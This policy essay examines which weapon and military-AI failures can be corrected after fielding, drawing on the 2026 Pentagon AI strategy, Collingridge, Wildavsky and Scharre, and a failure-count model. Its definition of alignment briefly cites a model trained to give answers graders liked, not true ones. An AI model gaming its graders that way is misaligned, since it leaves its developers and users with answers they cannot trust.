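# Which weapon failures can be fixed after deployment, and which cannot

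## What does it mean to fix a weapon after it has been deployed?

Armed forces have always modified weapons in service, and software has made this much quicker. Much of what a modern missile, drone or radar does depends on code, which engineers can rewrite and send to the units that use these weapons. Defence ministries increasingly field weapons, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help direct weapons, while some of their faults are still unknown, and plan to correct those faults through later updates.

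How well this works depends on the fault. Suppose a small reconnaissance drone steers by satellite signals. The enemy jams the signals, and the drone drifts off course and crashes in a field. The operator sees the crash, and the manufacturer's engineers study the flight log. The next week, after the loss of a single drone, all the others of that type receive software that lets them steer by comparing their camera picture with a map.

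Suppose instead that an air-defence battery, a unit with a radar and missiles for shooting down aircraft, detects a friendly jet on its way home. The battery's computer labels the jet an incoming missile. The crew has seconds to decide, and fires, much as US Patriot crews did in Iraq in 2003. Engineers may find the cause of this failure too, and their fix may protect the next pilot, but it comes too late for the one who died.

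### Fielding before development ends

In the textbook order, a manufacturer develops a weapon, testers try it, and then the factory builds it in quantity. Concurrency means producing and fielding a weapon before its development and testing are finished. Military units get the weapon sooner, sometimes by years, but any fault that testers find late is already in every copy built so far, and someone has to refit them. The best-known American case is the F-35 fighter: Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. Refitting an aircraft is slow and expensive, but updating software costs little, which makes concurrency more tempting than it used to be. With AI, the overlap between development and use may never end. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that generative models, the kind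 behind chatbots, do many tasks and change constantly. Testers can therefore no longer learn much from a single test before deployment.

### The systems involved

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Pentagon places operator-supervised weapons between the two. These can act alone, but a person watches and can step in. A weapon's category depends on its rules of use as well as the machine itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must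 still decide whether it attacks.

An AI decision-support system sorts information and makes recommendations for people to decide on, but does not fire weapons itself. The Pentagon's main one is Maven, which began in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. Maven now does much more than that. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used the AI model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. At that pace, people have little time to catch an error in a recommendation before it can lead to a strike.

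Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft by radio, and a friendly aircraft should send back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed, or its crew may have switched it off or loaded the wrong code.

In AI research, alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. A highly capable model can still be badly aligned. For instance, it may have learned in training to produce answers that its graders liked, when its developers wanted true answers.

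### The correction loop

Fixing a weapon after deployment takes six steps, which together form the correction loop: noticing the failure, reporting it, diagnosing it, changing the weapon, testing the change and distributing it. Different people carry out each step, and a delay at any step delays the fix.

The people operating the weapon are usually the ones who notice a failure. The drone's pilot sees the screen go wrong. The air-defence crew may believe it has destroyed a missile, and learn otherwise only when an air base reports a missing jet. The unit's officers report equipment faults through maintenance channels and refer deaths to a safety or legal investigation. The report has to reach the programme office, the military staff who manage that weapon's purchase and upkeep. There, government engineers diagnose the fault with the manufacturer, which often holds the source code. They study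 logs, recordings and wreckage, and try to reproduce the failure.

The manufacturer's programmers, or a military software team, then make the change, increasingly using AI to write the code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that, under a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026, developers remain accountable for such code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models, versions and major datasets they used, which should help whoever diagnoses the next failure.

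The programme's own testers and independent testers in each service do the testing. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Sean Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, found a good deal of friction in testing because each service's test authority sets its own threshold for sufficient evidence and none has to accept another's results, even for software that does the same job. Pentagon rules also require test data independent of the data the contractor used to train the model, so a service that adopts another's model may have to reformat its own data before it can begin testing.

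Before a fix can be distributed, an official must grant the software an "authority to operate" on a military network. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. In the Army, approval for the office network does not cover devices in the field, which need a separate assessment. Units then have to install the update. A drone fix can therefore arrive within a week only if a force has shortened or skipped the last two steps.

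The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which covers nearly all the steps in fixing a deployed weapon. It also defines "AI incident response", from detection to recovery, but the incidents covered are degraded performance and lost data. That definition is a poor fit for a targeting model that works as specified and recommends the wrong building.

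### Four kinds of change

People other than engineers can also fix a weapon. A force has at least four options for fixing the air-defence battery, and they differ in speed and cost.

A software change might alter the rule the computer uses to distinguish a jet from a missile. Copying it to every battery costs almost nothing, but the change can also introduce a new fault in every battery at once. The risk is greater when the update replaces the AI model, because a new model may behave differently on tasks the old one handled well. A hardware change, such as a better radio link to headquarters, requires parts, technicians and time out of service for each vehicle.

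Changing the operating rules can take an afternoon. A commander can order batteries to hold fire on a certain kind of target until headquarters confirms it, without any change to the weapon itself, but the crew will then respond more slowly to a real missile. Retraining can do more to change how crews make judgements, for example by teaching operators when to doubt the label on the screen, but instructors must reach every crew and repeat the training as people rotate out. A serious failure will often require several of these changes together, so a force that counts only software updates will overestimate how fast it can fix the problem.

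### The official case for learning in the field

The strongest current official case for this way of working comes from the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. On 9 January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy memorandum. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, opened its data to AI developers, and told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. His reasoning, spread across several headings, is that military AI is a race, commercial models improve very quickly, and the side that learns faster wins, so a force that waits for a finished system will field an obsolete one.

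Under this plan, Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects" and called for rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning and improvement". One project, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial chatbots. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management up to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps that end in an attack. The public text applies the same sentence about failure to both projects. On its face, it treats an agent's error about a target as a chance to learn, just like a chatbot's error on a travel form.

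Hegseth wants the correction loop to give an advantage over the enemy. He writes that success will come from continuous field experiments, with feedback in days and "updates faster than the enemy can adapt". The drone under jamming is an example, since the enemy will change the jammer as soon as the drone copes with it. He also ordered modular designs that let a program manager swap one component without the original contractor's help. A companion memorandum of the same day requires acquisition chiefs, from the 2028 budget, to set aside funds for software increments and component swaps, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. To track progress, Hegseth asked for measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact. He did not ask for a count of failures found or harm done, although "mission impact"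 could include them.

The best-known provision requires the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Hegseth does not order anyone to deploy every model, but his demand puts much the same pressure on testers as such an order would.

He may regard testing itself as an obstacle, though this is less clear than critics and supporters tend to assume. He calls for an end to "blockers" to data sharing, hiring, test and evaluation, and other activities. Read literally, that could mean removing whatever holds up testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts test requirements among the obstacles. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient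 AI Development* quotes his speech three days later, in which he said that barriers in test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks". That remark also suggests he sees test requirements as obstacles. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements, but only those that Congress has not written into law.

Hegseth wants his department to work on the understanding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not define "alignment". He may mean it in the researchers' sense, in which case he is knowingly accepting models that do not quite pursue what their users intend. He may instead mean agreement among offices, as officials often do, which also fits the surrounding paragraph about learning speed and cycle times. He does not estimate the size of either risk, so the comparison rests on his judgement.

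### What has happened since January

The memorandum appears to stand unamended, since GAO still treated it as the department's most recent AI strategy in October 2026. On 5 June, however, President Trump signed a higher-level memorandum, NSPM-11. He repeated the call to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but he also required testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". NSPM-11 defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which comes close to what researchers mean by alignment. So the president asked for assurance of steerability, although his secretary may have been ready to accept imperfect alignment.

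Kane and Chaudhry argue that NSPM-11 makes no one responsible for assurance and orders new models into use within a month. The public text does not fully support either claim. It does not contain the one-month rule, which comes from Hegseth's memorandum, and it gives the secretary and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to produce standard test methods. Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. In December 2025, Congress had set other requirements, including a team to assess AI models by June 2026. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these requirements.

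Implementation has been quick in some places and late in others. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil by September 2026, and that officials planned to extend its most advanced models to secret and top-secret networks. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the July date for the pace-setting projects' first demonstrations and had made no statement about their status by mid-August. In January Hegseth promised that the chatbot Grok would join GenAI.mil within the month, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it arrived on 31 August. This is not a clean test of the 30-day rule, because bringing in a new vendor is harder than updating an existing model, but the seven-month delay is closer to Courtney's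 figures for authorisation than to Hegseth's target. The push for speed has also reached air defence. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

The staff who would notice and diagnose failures have not grown at the same rate. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. In the autumn the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's programmes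 are to continue without interruption, but that its website now names only two officials and spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System. This matters for the correction loop because contractors and outside users who find a fault in Maven need to know who answers for it.

Hegseth's strategy relies on learning from failures. The argument examined here is that correcting a weapon after fielding lowers risk only for failures that are repeatable, observable and survivable. A failure is repeatable if its cause will recur in similar conditions, so that engineers can reproduce it and a fix can prevent later cases. It is observable if the people able to correct it recognise it as a failure and can trace it to a cause. It is survivable if it leaves the responsible force or state able to correct the cause and go on.

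## Why must a failure be repeatable, observable and survivable?

Each condition comes from the correction loop. If one of them is missing, some step of the loop either cannot happen or achieves nothing.

A fix can only prevent later failures. Suppose a drone drifted off course because it met one particular jammer in one valley while it had a loose antenna cable. If no other drone will ever meet that combination, new software for the whole fleet prevents nothing. Repeatability also matters before a fix is written, because engineers and testers who cannot reproduce a failure have to guess at its cause and cannot check the guess.

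For a failure to be repeatable, only its cause has to recur, since no two shootdowns involve the same aircraft, weather and crew. Investigators have some choice in how broadly they describe that cause. If they stop at a narrow one, such as the computer mislabeling a jet that descends at a particular angle, engineers can remove it completely, but the fix may save no one because the same situation may never come up again. A broader cause, such as crews trusting the screen when they have only seconds to decide, will come up in every war, but no update can remove it.

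A failure cannot be fixed until somebody able to act sees that it happened, and this can take a very long time. Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), a study of how the United States regulated five civilian hazards, including toxic chemicals and nuclear power, found that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some 25 years to accumulate. Farmers had earlier adopted arsenic sprays, apparently because crop yields rose at once. Meanwhile, the arsenic in some orchard soils climbed to more than 40 times its natural level. Targeting software can mislead its users in much the same way, because a headquarters can easily count the targets it processes each day but cannot easily see who was in the buildings.

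Somebody also has to trace the failure to a cause. Morone and Woodhouse describe a police department that puts more officers in the subways and then sees crime fall. The new tactic may have caused the drop, or a change in the economy or the weather may have. A commander who tightens the firing rules and then sees fewer friendly-fire incidents has the same problem, because friendly aircraft may have flown less that month.

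Finally, the remaining steps require surviving engineers, source code, a working headquarters and a state that can pay for the work. If the failure destroys these, no one can complete the fix, even if everyone understood the cause in the last few minutes.

### Where the conditions come from

Scholars of civilian technology worked out most of this in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1980 David Collingridge, who wrote on technology policy, described the problem now called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he looked for decisions whose mistakes people could discover and remedy quickly, and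 which, if wrong, would cost little more than the right choice. He counted the cost of the remedy separately, as the "control cost".

In these terms, a software update lowers the control cost and can shorten the time to a remedy, but it does not reduce the cost of the mistake already made.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, defended learning by trial and error in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against harm. He argued that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them. The first models of any technology are seldom reliable, and they improve because users find the faults. The fewer the trials, the fewer the mistakes to learn from and "the more error remains uncorrected". Proving in advance that no harm will occur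 is enormously expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Doing nothing also carries risks. For example, an army that keeps its old air-defence system because the new one is unproven goes on losing people to the old one's faults.

Wildavsky advocated trial and error, but he wanted a balance between anticipation, which means preventing harm before it occurs, and resilience, the capacity to recover afterwards. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, explain that he leaned towards resilience because people often cannot know everything that good anticipation requires. They must know what will go wrong, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Even so, the 1979 letter recommends guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. *The Prophylactic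 Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) considers a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe. It concludes that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover, which is very nearly the condition of survivability.

Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* seems to draw the exception differently. According to Short's summary in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it. His two tests give opposite answers for an unintended nuclear launch. The 1978 test depends on whether anyone could recover, so it favours anticipation. The 1988 test depends on how much people know in advance, and it favours resilience because they know little about how such a launch would come about. The 1978 test is better here,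 since a state that no longer exists cannot recover. Wildavsky may never have meant the later test to cover such a case, because he also advises people in the book to sample the unknown "in small doses", which is impossible with a nuclear exchange.

Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that the United States had badly regulated technologies capable of catastrophe, and were surprised by how sensible the process was. They concluded that trial and error works well when the effects of errors are "bearably mild" and intelligible feedback arrives fairly promptly. They did not list recurrence as a condition, and perhaps did not need to, because farmers spray their crops every season and reactors run every day. But wars are intermittent, and the next enemy may have different equipment, so a force cannot assume that a cause of failure will recur.

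When the conditions are absent, Morone and Woodhouse advise creating them so that trial and error can proceed. Their best example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. It then relaxed the rules step by step as test results and experience accumulated. An escaped organism would probably have died outside the laboratory, so a mistake by the regulators was likely to be survivable.

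### Two meanings of "no second try"

Whether a failure is survivable depends on who has to survive it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. He calls a risk "endurable" if they can recover or find a way to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them for good. A friendly-fire death is terminal for the person killed. Bostrom writes that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities hit without being terminal for humanity.

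A fratricide kills the pilot, but the army survives and still has the radar recordings, the crew's testimony and the manufacturer's engineers. It can therefore complete all six steps of the loop. Since the army is able to learn from the failure, anyone who objects to relying on correction here has to argue that learning this way does unacceptable harm. That moral claim is open to argument, and it depends on how many people die, what they agreed to, how many lives the weapon saves in the meantime, and whether the army could have learned the same thing more safely.

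Wildavsky would have weighed such deaths against the total benefit. Short quotes his criterion, "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm'", and explains his "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays safe only if its parts, which in an army are people, take risks. Short objects that this reasoning ignores fairness, because people whose lives are endangered by others' errors will not find much comfort in benefits that are often vague. This objection is stronger for a family killed in a mistaken strike, who accepted no such risk and get nothing from the improved software, than for a pilot, who joined the force and gains something from better air defence. Two failures that kill the same number of people and are equally correctable can therefore differ a good deal in how acceptable they are.

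The claim about a nuclear exchange, by contrast, is factual and holds however much harm one considers acceptable. If the exchange destroys a state's government, forces and laboratories, nobody is left there to diagnose the fault or distribute a fix. Bostrom writes that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" with risks that threaten humanity as a whole.

The factual claim weakens as the exchange gets smaller, because one or both governments might still function afterward, and other nuclear states would certainly study what had happened. The moral objection weakens much less, because even a small exchange could kill a very large number of people.

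### Sorting weapon failures by the conditions

Morone and Woodhouse left military technology out of their study, so anyone applying such conditions to weapons has to work from the definitions. Six kinds of failure would ordinarily sort like this:

| Failure | Repeatable? | Observable? | Survivable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation drift in a small drone | Yes, until the enemy changes the jammer | Yes: the operator sees it and the log records it | Yes |
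| Missed target | Usually: testers can recreate the shot on a range | The miss, yes; the cause, not always | Usually, though a ship that depended on the shot may sink |
| Misclassification of a friendly aircraft | Yes, if similar radar tracks get the same label | Usually, if the crew fires; often not, if it holds fire | Yes for the force; often not for the aircrew |
| Mistaken strike on civilians | Often: the same bad data can lead to another | Doubtful: the strike may look like a success | Yes for the force; not for the dead |
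| False attack warning | The sensor fault, yes; the crisis around it, no | Yes, once no attack arrives | Yes, if nobody launches in response |
| Unintended launch | In principle, but too rarely to learn from the count | The launch, yes; evidence of the cause may not outlast a counter-attack | Usually, for a conventional missile; perhaps not, for a nuclear one |

The failures that are hardest to correct are not always the deadliest. After a mistaken strike on civilians, the force is still fully able to learn from the error, but the programme office might not hear about it. A misclassification that does no harm can be just as hard to notice. If the crew doubts the label and holds fire, the force loses the information from that near miss unless somebody writes it down.

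What people do next largely determines the harm from a false attack warning. If the officers on duty wait and no missile arrives, engineers can take the sensor apart and find the fault, with little damage done. If the officers' superiors launch, the same fault may be the last one anyone in that state has a chance to study. The outcome depends on how long people have to decide and whether they use that time.

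An unintended launch raises a further difficulty, because so rare a failure gives people almost nothing to count. Morone and Woodhouse ran into this problem with reactors. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal. For a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, it implied a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 that an accident would promptly kill one person. A hundred reactors that just met this goal would have one such accident a century:

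100 reactors × 1/10,000 per year = 1/100 per year.

Several decades of safe operation therefore could not show whether the industry had met the goal. For the same reason, several decades without an unintended launch are only weak evidence that the chance of one is tiny.

A failure that is too rare to learn from directly may still have parts that recur. Reactor engineers used fault-tree analysis to break an accident down into smaller events, such as a pump failing or the power going out, which happen often enough to measure, and then combined the probabilities. This only partly solved the problem, because the analysts could overlook a sequence of events or treat two safety systems as independent when a single fault would disable both.

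### Are the conditions necessary, sufficient or matters of degree?

A failure can be repeatable, observable and survivable and still go unfixed. In the 1920s American officials knew that apples carried too much arsenic and why. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the Department of Agriculture spent a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. Then a British family fell ill from imported American apples, Britain threatened to ban American produce, and the exporters' association acted to limit the arsenic on fruit sent abroad. Residues on fruit sold in the United States stayed above the British limit because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress. The failure met all three conditions throughout, but the growers lacked a reason to act. An armed force may also lack a reason to fix a weapon when the people harmed have no say over its budget. In other cases there may be no good fix,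 since no change to an air-defence battery's software can make an aircraft's dead transponder reply.

Whether these conditions are necessary depends on the claim. People can lower a risk before anything has visibly gone wrong. The United States banned most fluorocarbon aerosols based on scientific theory, without direct evidence that they had harmed the ozone layer. People can even benefit from a mistaken diagnosis. In the early days of pesticides, farmers blamed spraying for livestock deaths. The cases investigated seem to have come from careless use or wrong labels, but the alarm encouraged scientists to develop better tests.

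These examples would refute a claim that risk falls only when somebody observes a failure and explains it correctly, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim about correcting weapons after fielding. Banning a chemical on theoretical grounds requires anticipating the harm, and early fielding cuts that anticipation short. Learning the right lesson from a wrong diagnosis is luck, and no force can plan on it. If a failure destroyed the first state to suffer it, other states might learn from it, but the state that fielded the weapon would not. All three conditions therefore look necessary for a force that intends to learn from its own failures.

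These three conditions are also matters of degree, and Morone and Woodhouse treat their two conditions that way. A fault may appear on one flight in ten or one in a million, and feedback may take an hour or a generation. An army that loses a tenth of its engineers will correct its weapons more slowly, and it becomes unable to correct them only when it has lost nearly all its engineers.

These properties are also connected in ways that make correction harder. Engineers learn quickly from a fault that recurs often, but it also does more harm while they work on it. The worst failures tend to be rare, which limits the harm but gives engineers little practice with them.

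### Can an organisation learn without failing?

Wildavsky's objection applies to a force that tolerates no dangerous failures, because it will have none to study and its crews will meet their first real emergency without experience. One reply comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the national air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

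In 1991 La Porte and Paula Consolini described such organisations as reluctant to learn their main task by ordinary trial and error, because the harm from a major failure outweighs the value of its lesson. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, attributes this reluctance to the fear "that the first error will be the last trial", a phrase that goes back to La Porte and Consolini's work.

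Such organisations still learn a great deal, but they try to do it without disasters of their own. Roberts's survey of the field includes learning from near misses, other organisations' accidents and simulation, as well as from direct experience. The carriers were also good at catching small errors before they grew. One crew member would watch another carry out a task. The ships used 20 different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered telephones, so that a warning could get through if one device failed. In an emergency, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

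This is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety requires large failures. But Wildavsky wanted failure in small doses, so on this point he is closer to the Berkeley group than his attack on "trial without error" might suggest. The remaining dispute is whether people who study small errors learn enough about large ones.

High-reliability research does not settle this. Roberts acknowledges that most studies choose organisations that the researchers already believe to be reliable, or think should be. Without comparable organisations that failed, nobody can be sure which practices made the chosen ones reliable. Roberts also writes that all three original organisations took many years to reach the standard the group observed, and that the researchers knew little about those years. Earlier crews may have learned through fatal accidents, in which case Wildavsky was partly right about how such organisations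 come to exist.

Morone and Woodhouse accept that air traffic control has come close to operating without error, but they call it an exception because people there have nearly complete information and can go wrong in only a limited number of ways. Neither condition holds on a battlefield, where the enemy is working to make the information worse. Landing aircraft on a carrier is a military task, but crews practise it repeatedly under conditions that the ship largely controls. An air-defence crew in the first week of a war is closer to what Morone and Woodhouse call crisis decision-making, with scarce information, very little time and almost no margin for error.

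For crises they recommend simulation, which pilots and air traffic controllers already use, and they mention that war games serve much the same purpose. Simulation lets a crew make its first mistakes when nobody is in the air. But the crew can practise only the situations that the designers thought to include. If the designers left out a friendly jet with a dead transponder, the crew will first face that problem with live missiles.

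## How much harm happens before a fix arrives?

When a flaw gets past the simulator and the test range, crews meet it in service. How much harm it does there depends on how many failures it causes before a fix reaches them, and on how well the fix works. A simple model needs seven quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Exposures a day, such as aircraft tracked | 1,000 |
| p | Chance that the flaw causes a failure on one exposure | 1/10,000 |
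| q | Chance that people able to correct a failure recognise it | 0.5 |
| T | Days from recognition to a working fix | 60 |
| e | Fix effectiveness, the share of the failure rate that the fix removes | 0.8 |
| R | Days of service left after the fix | about 920 |
| L | Loss per failure | varies |

The expected harm is then roughly:

L × [1/q + NpT + (1 − e)NpR]

Here 1/q is the average number of failures up to and including the first one that somebody recognises. If people recognise half of all failures, this average is two. The flaw causes Np failures a day, so NpT more happen during the T days engineers take to prepare and distribute the fix. The last term, (1 − e)NpR, is the number of failures that happen afterwards because the fix is imperfect.

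In the example, the flaw causes one failure every ten days. If the weapon stays in service for 1,000 days and nobody corrects the flaw, there are 100 failures. With correction, two failures happen in the 20 days or so before somebody recognises one, and six more in the next 60 days, before the fix arrives. The fix cuts the failure rate to a fifth, so the remaining 920 days add about 18 failures. The total is about 26, including the 8 before the fix, so correction prevents about 74 failures.

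### Speed and effectiveness

More than two-thirds of the remaining failures come after the fix, so improving the fix can matter more than hurrying it:

| Change to the example | Failures before the fix | Failures after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Fix arrives in 30 days | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Fix effectiveness rises to 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Fix effectiveness falls to 0.7 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
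| Fix arrives in 20 days, with effectiveness 0.7 | 4 | 29 | 33 |
| People recognise only 1 failure in 20 | 26 | 15 | 41 |

For hardware, 0.8 is a little optimistic. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a 2011 handbook on improving reliability during development, gives a historical average of 0.70 and a range of 0.55 to 0.85, and notes that software fixes may be more effective. It warns that engineers who start a fix before testing ends may produce a less effective one. A programme that saves 40 days this way could therefore end up with more failures, as the table shows.

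Supporters of rapid updates can fairly reply that a fast programme can try again. If engineers get a second attempt at what the first fix left behind, the fast and slow programmes both have about 14 failures. With a third attempt, the fast one has fewer. Speed also matters much more in a short war. In a 100-day campaign, the uncorrected flaw causes 10 failures. A fix after 60 days lowers that only to about 8, but a fix after a week lowers it to about 4. In his memorandum, Hegseth asks for measures of cycle time, which is close to T, but for nothing that clearly corresponds to e, though e may matter more in a long deployment.

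### What the model assumes

The model assumes that exposures are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. Every failure also has the same chance of being recognised, whether or not people noticed earlier ones. The model further assumes that the force keeps using the weapon at the same rate while it waits for a fix, that the enemy does not learn to trigger the flaw, and that the fix adds no new flaw. The weapon must also stay in service long enough for someone to recognise a failure.

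The harm can be lower or higher than these assumptions imply. A temporary order to hold fire on doubtful targets can prevent most of the six failures during the wait. But people may miss failures for a shared reason, such as nobody visiting the buildings that a force has bombed. Then q for that kind of failure is close to zero, however good the reporting is elsewhere. This is one reason forces under-report civilian deaths.

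The results are also averages. The first recognised failure comes after 20 days on average, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that it takes more than 60 days.

### Drones and airliners

Suppose each failure destroys a small drone worth $2,000. The force loses $16,000 worth of drones before the fix and saves about $148,000 worth over the whole period. Nobody dies and the engineers learn something about jamming, so few people would object.

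If each failure instead destroyed an airliner with 150 people aboard, the eight crashes before the fix would kill 1,200 people, and the 18 afterwards would kill about 2,700 more. Correction would still prevent nearly three-quarters of the crashes, as it did with the drones, but about 3,900 deaths would be unacceptable for an airline.

The saving of 74 failures is relative to leaving the flaw in place for good, which nobody would do with an airliner. Regulators would ground the type after the first crash or two, and airlines could keep flying their older aircraft while testers looked for the fault. The relevant comparison is with that delay, and a few months' delay does very little harm compared with 1,200 deaths.

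Weapons fall between these cases, because a delay can also lead to deaths. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection against an enemy tends to need sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative design needed to protect against a system's own faults, so a force has to give up some of one kind of protection to get more of the other.

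### Failures too rare to wait for

Suppose the flaw is a thousand times rarer, so that p is 1 in 10,000,000. The fleet still has a million exposures in 1,000 days, but the expected number of failures is now 0.1, and the chance that the flaw causes no failures in that time is roughly 90%. The average wait for a recognised failure would be 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

The formula does not apply here because it assumes that somebody eventually recognises a failure during service. A direct calculation must count only cases where the first recognised failure comes early enough for a fix to prevent another. In that calculation, correction lowers the expected number of failures by less than 2%.

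A chance of nearly 10% over three years hardly matters if the failure is the loss of one drone, but it is appalling if the failure is an unintended nuclear launch. Planning to learn from the first launch does almost nothing to reduce that chance, so nearly all the protection has to come from what designers, testers and commanders do beforehand.

### Failures that may end correction

The original example assumes that the force survives every failure and can go on working towards a fix. Suppose instead that each failure has a 10% chance of ending its ability to correct anything, perhaps because it provokes an attack that destroys the government or the laboratories. The chance of getting through eight such failures is:

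0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So the force has about a 43% chance of ever reaching the fix. (Allowing the number of failures to vary around eight, as it would in practice, raises this to about 45%.)

A faster fix is now much more valuable. If it takes a week instead of 60 days, there are about 2.7 failures beforehand, and the chance of surviving until the fix rises to 75%. But even an instant fix would leave the two failures that happen on average before anybody recognises one, and the chance of surviving both is only 81%. To do much better, the force has to make failures rarer or less dangerous before it fields the weapon. Adding up L for each failure also no longer makes sense here, because the state may lose everything it has in one of them.

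### One flaw in every weapon

The failures so far have happened one at a time, which gives people a chance to stop after the first, but copies of the same software can fail together. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this risk central to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study of weapons that choose their own targets. He defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a human operator can take corrective action. That depends on the weapon's power, how fast it engages targets, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. Because identical weapons are likely to have identical software flaws, he argues that a force should add up the damage potential of all the copies operating at once.

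His main comparison involves four weapons that attack radars. He supposes that all four use the same sensor and the same targeting software, which mistakes a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar:

| Weapon | What happens if the software is wrong |
|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | It flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little chance of finding a wrong target; the operator can stop firing more |
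| Harpy, a single-use drone that searches for radars | It searches for more than two and a half hours and can hit one wrong target; operators may be unable to recall those already in the air |
| A hypothetical drone that asks permission for each strike | It may propose many wrong targets, but a person has to approve each one |
| A hypothetical drone that needs no permission | It may attack wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, perhaps over 8 to 24 hours |

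The flaw is the same in every row, but the harm differs because people can step in at different points. Scharre is mainly concerned with how long it takes to stop a malfunctioning weapon, whereas T in the model measures the time until engineers have fixed it. A force that can stop the weapon at once can then take 60 days to fix it without further harm. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* proposes human "circuit breakers" to stop malfunctioning weapons, modeled on the trading halts that regulators introduced after the 2010 stock market "flash crash". But a software kill switch works only if the communications link is up and the weapon still obeys commands.

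His clearest example of a shared flaw did little harm by comparison. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testers had not found out what the software would do there. All eight aircraft ran the same code and met the same trigger on the same flight, so nobody could have used the first failure to protect the others.

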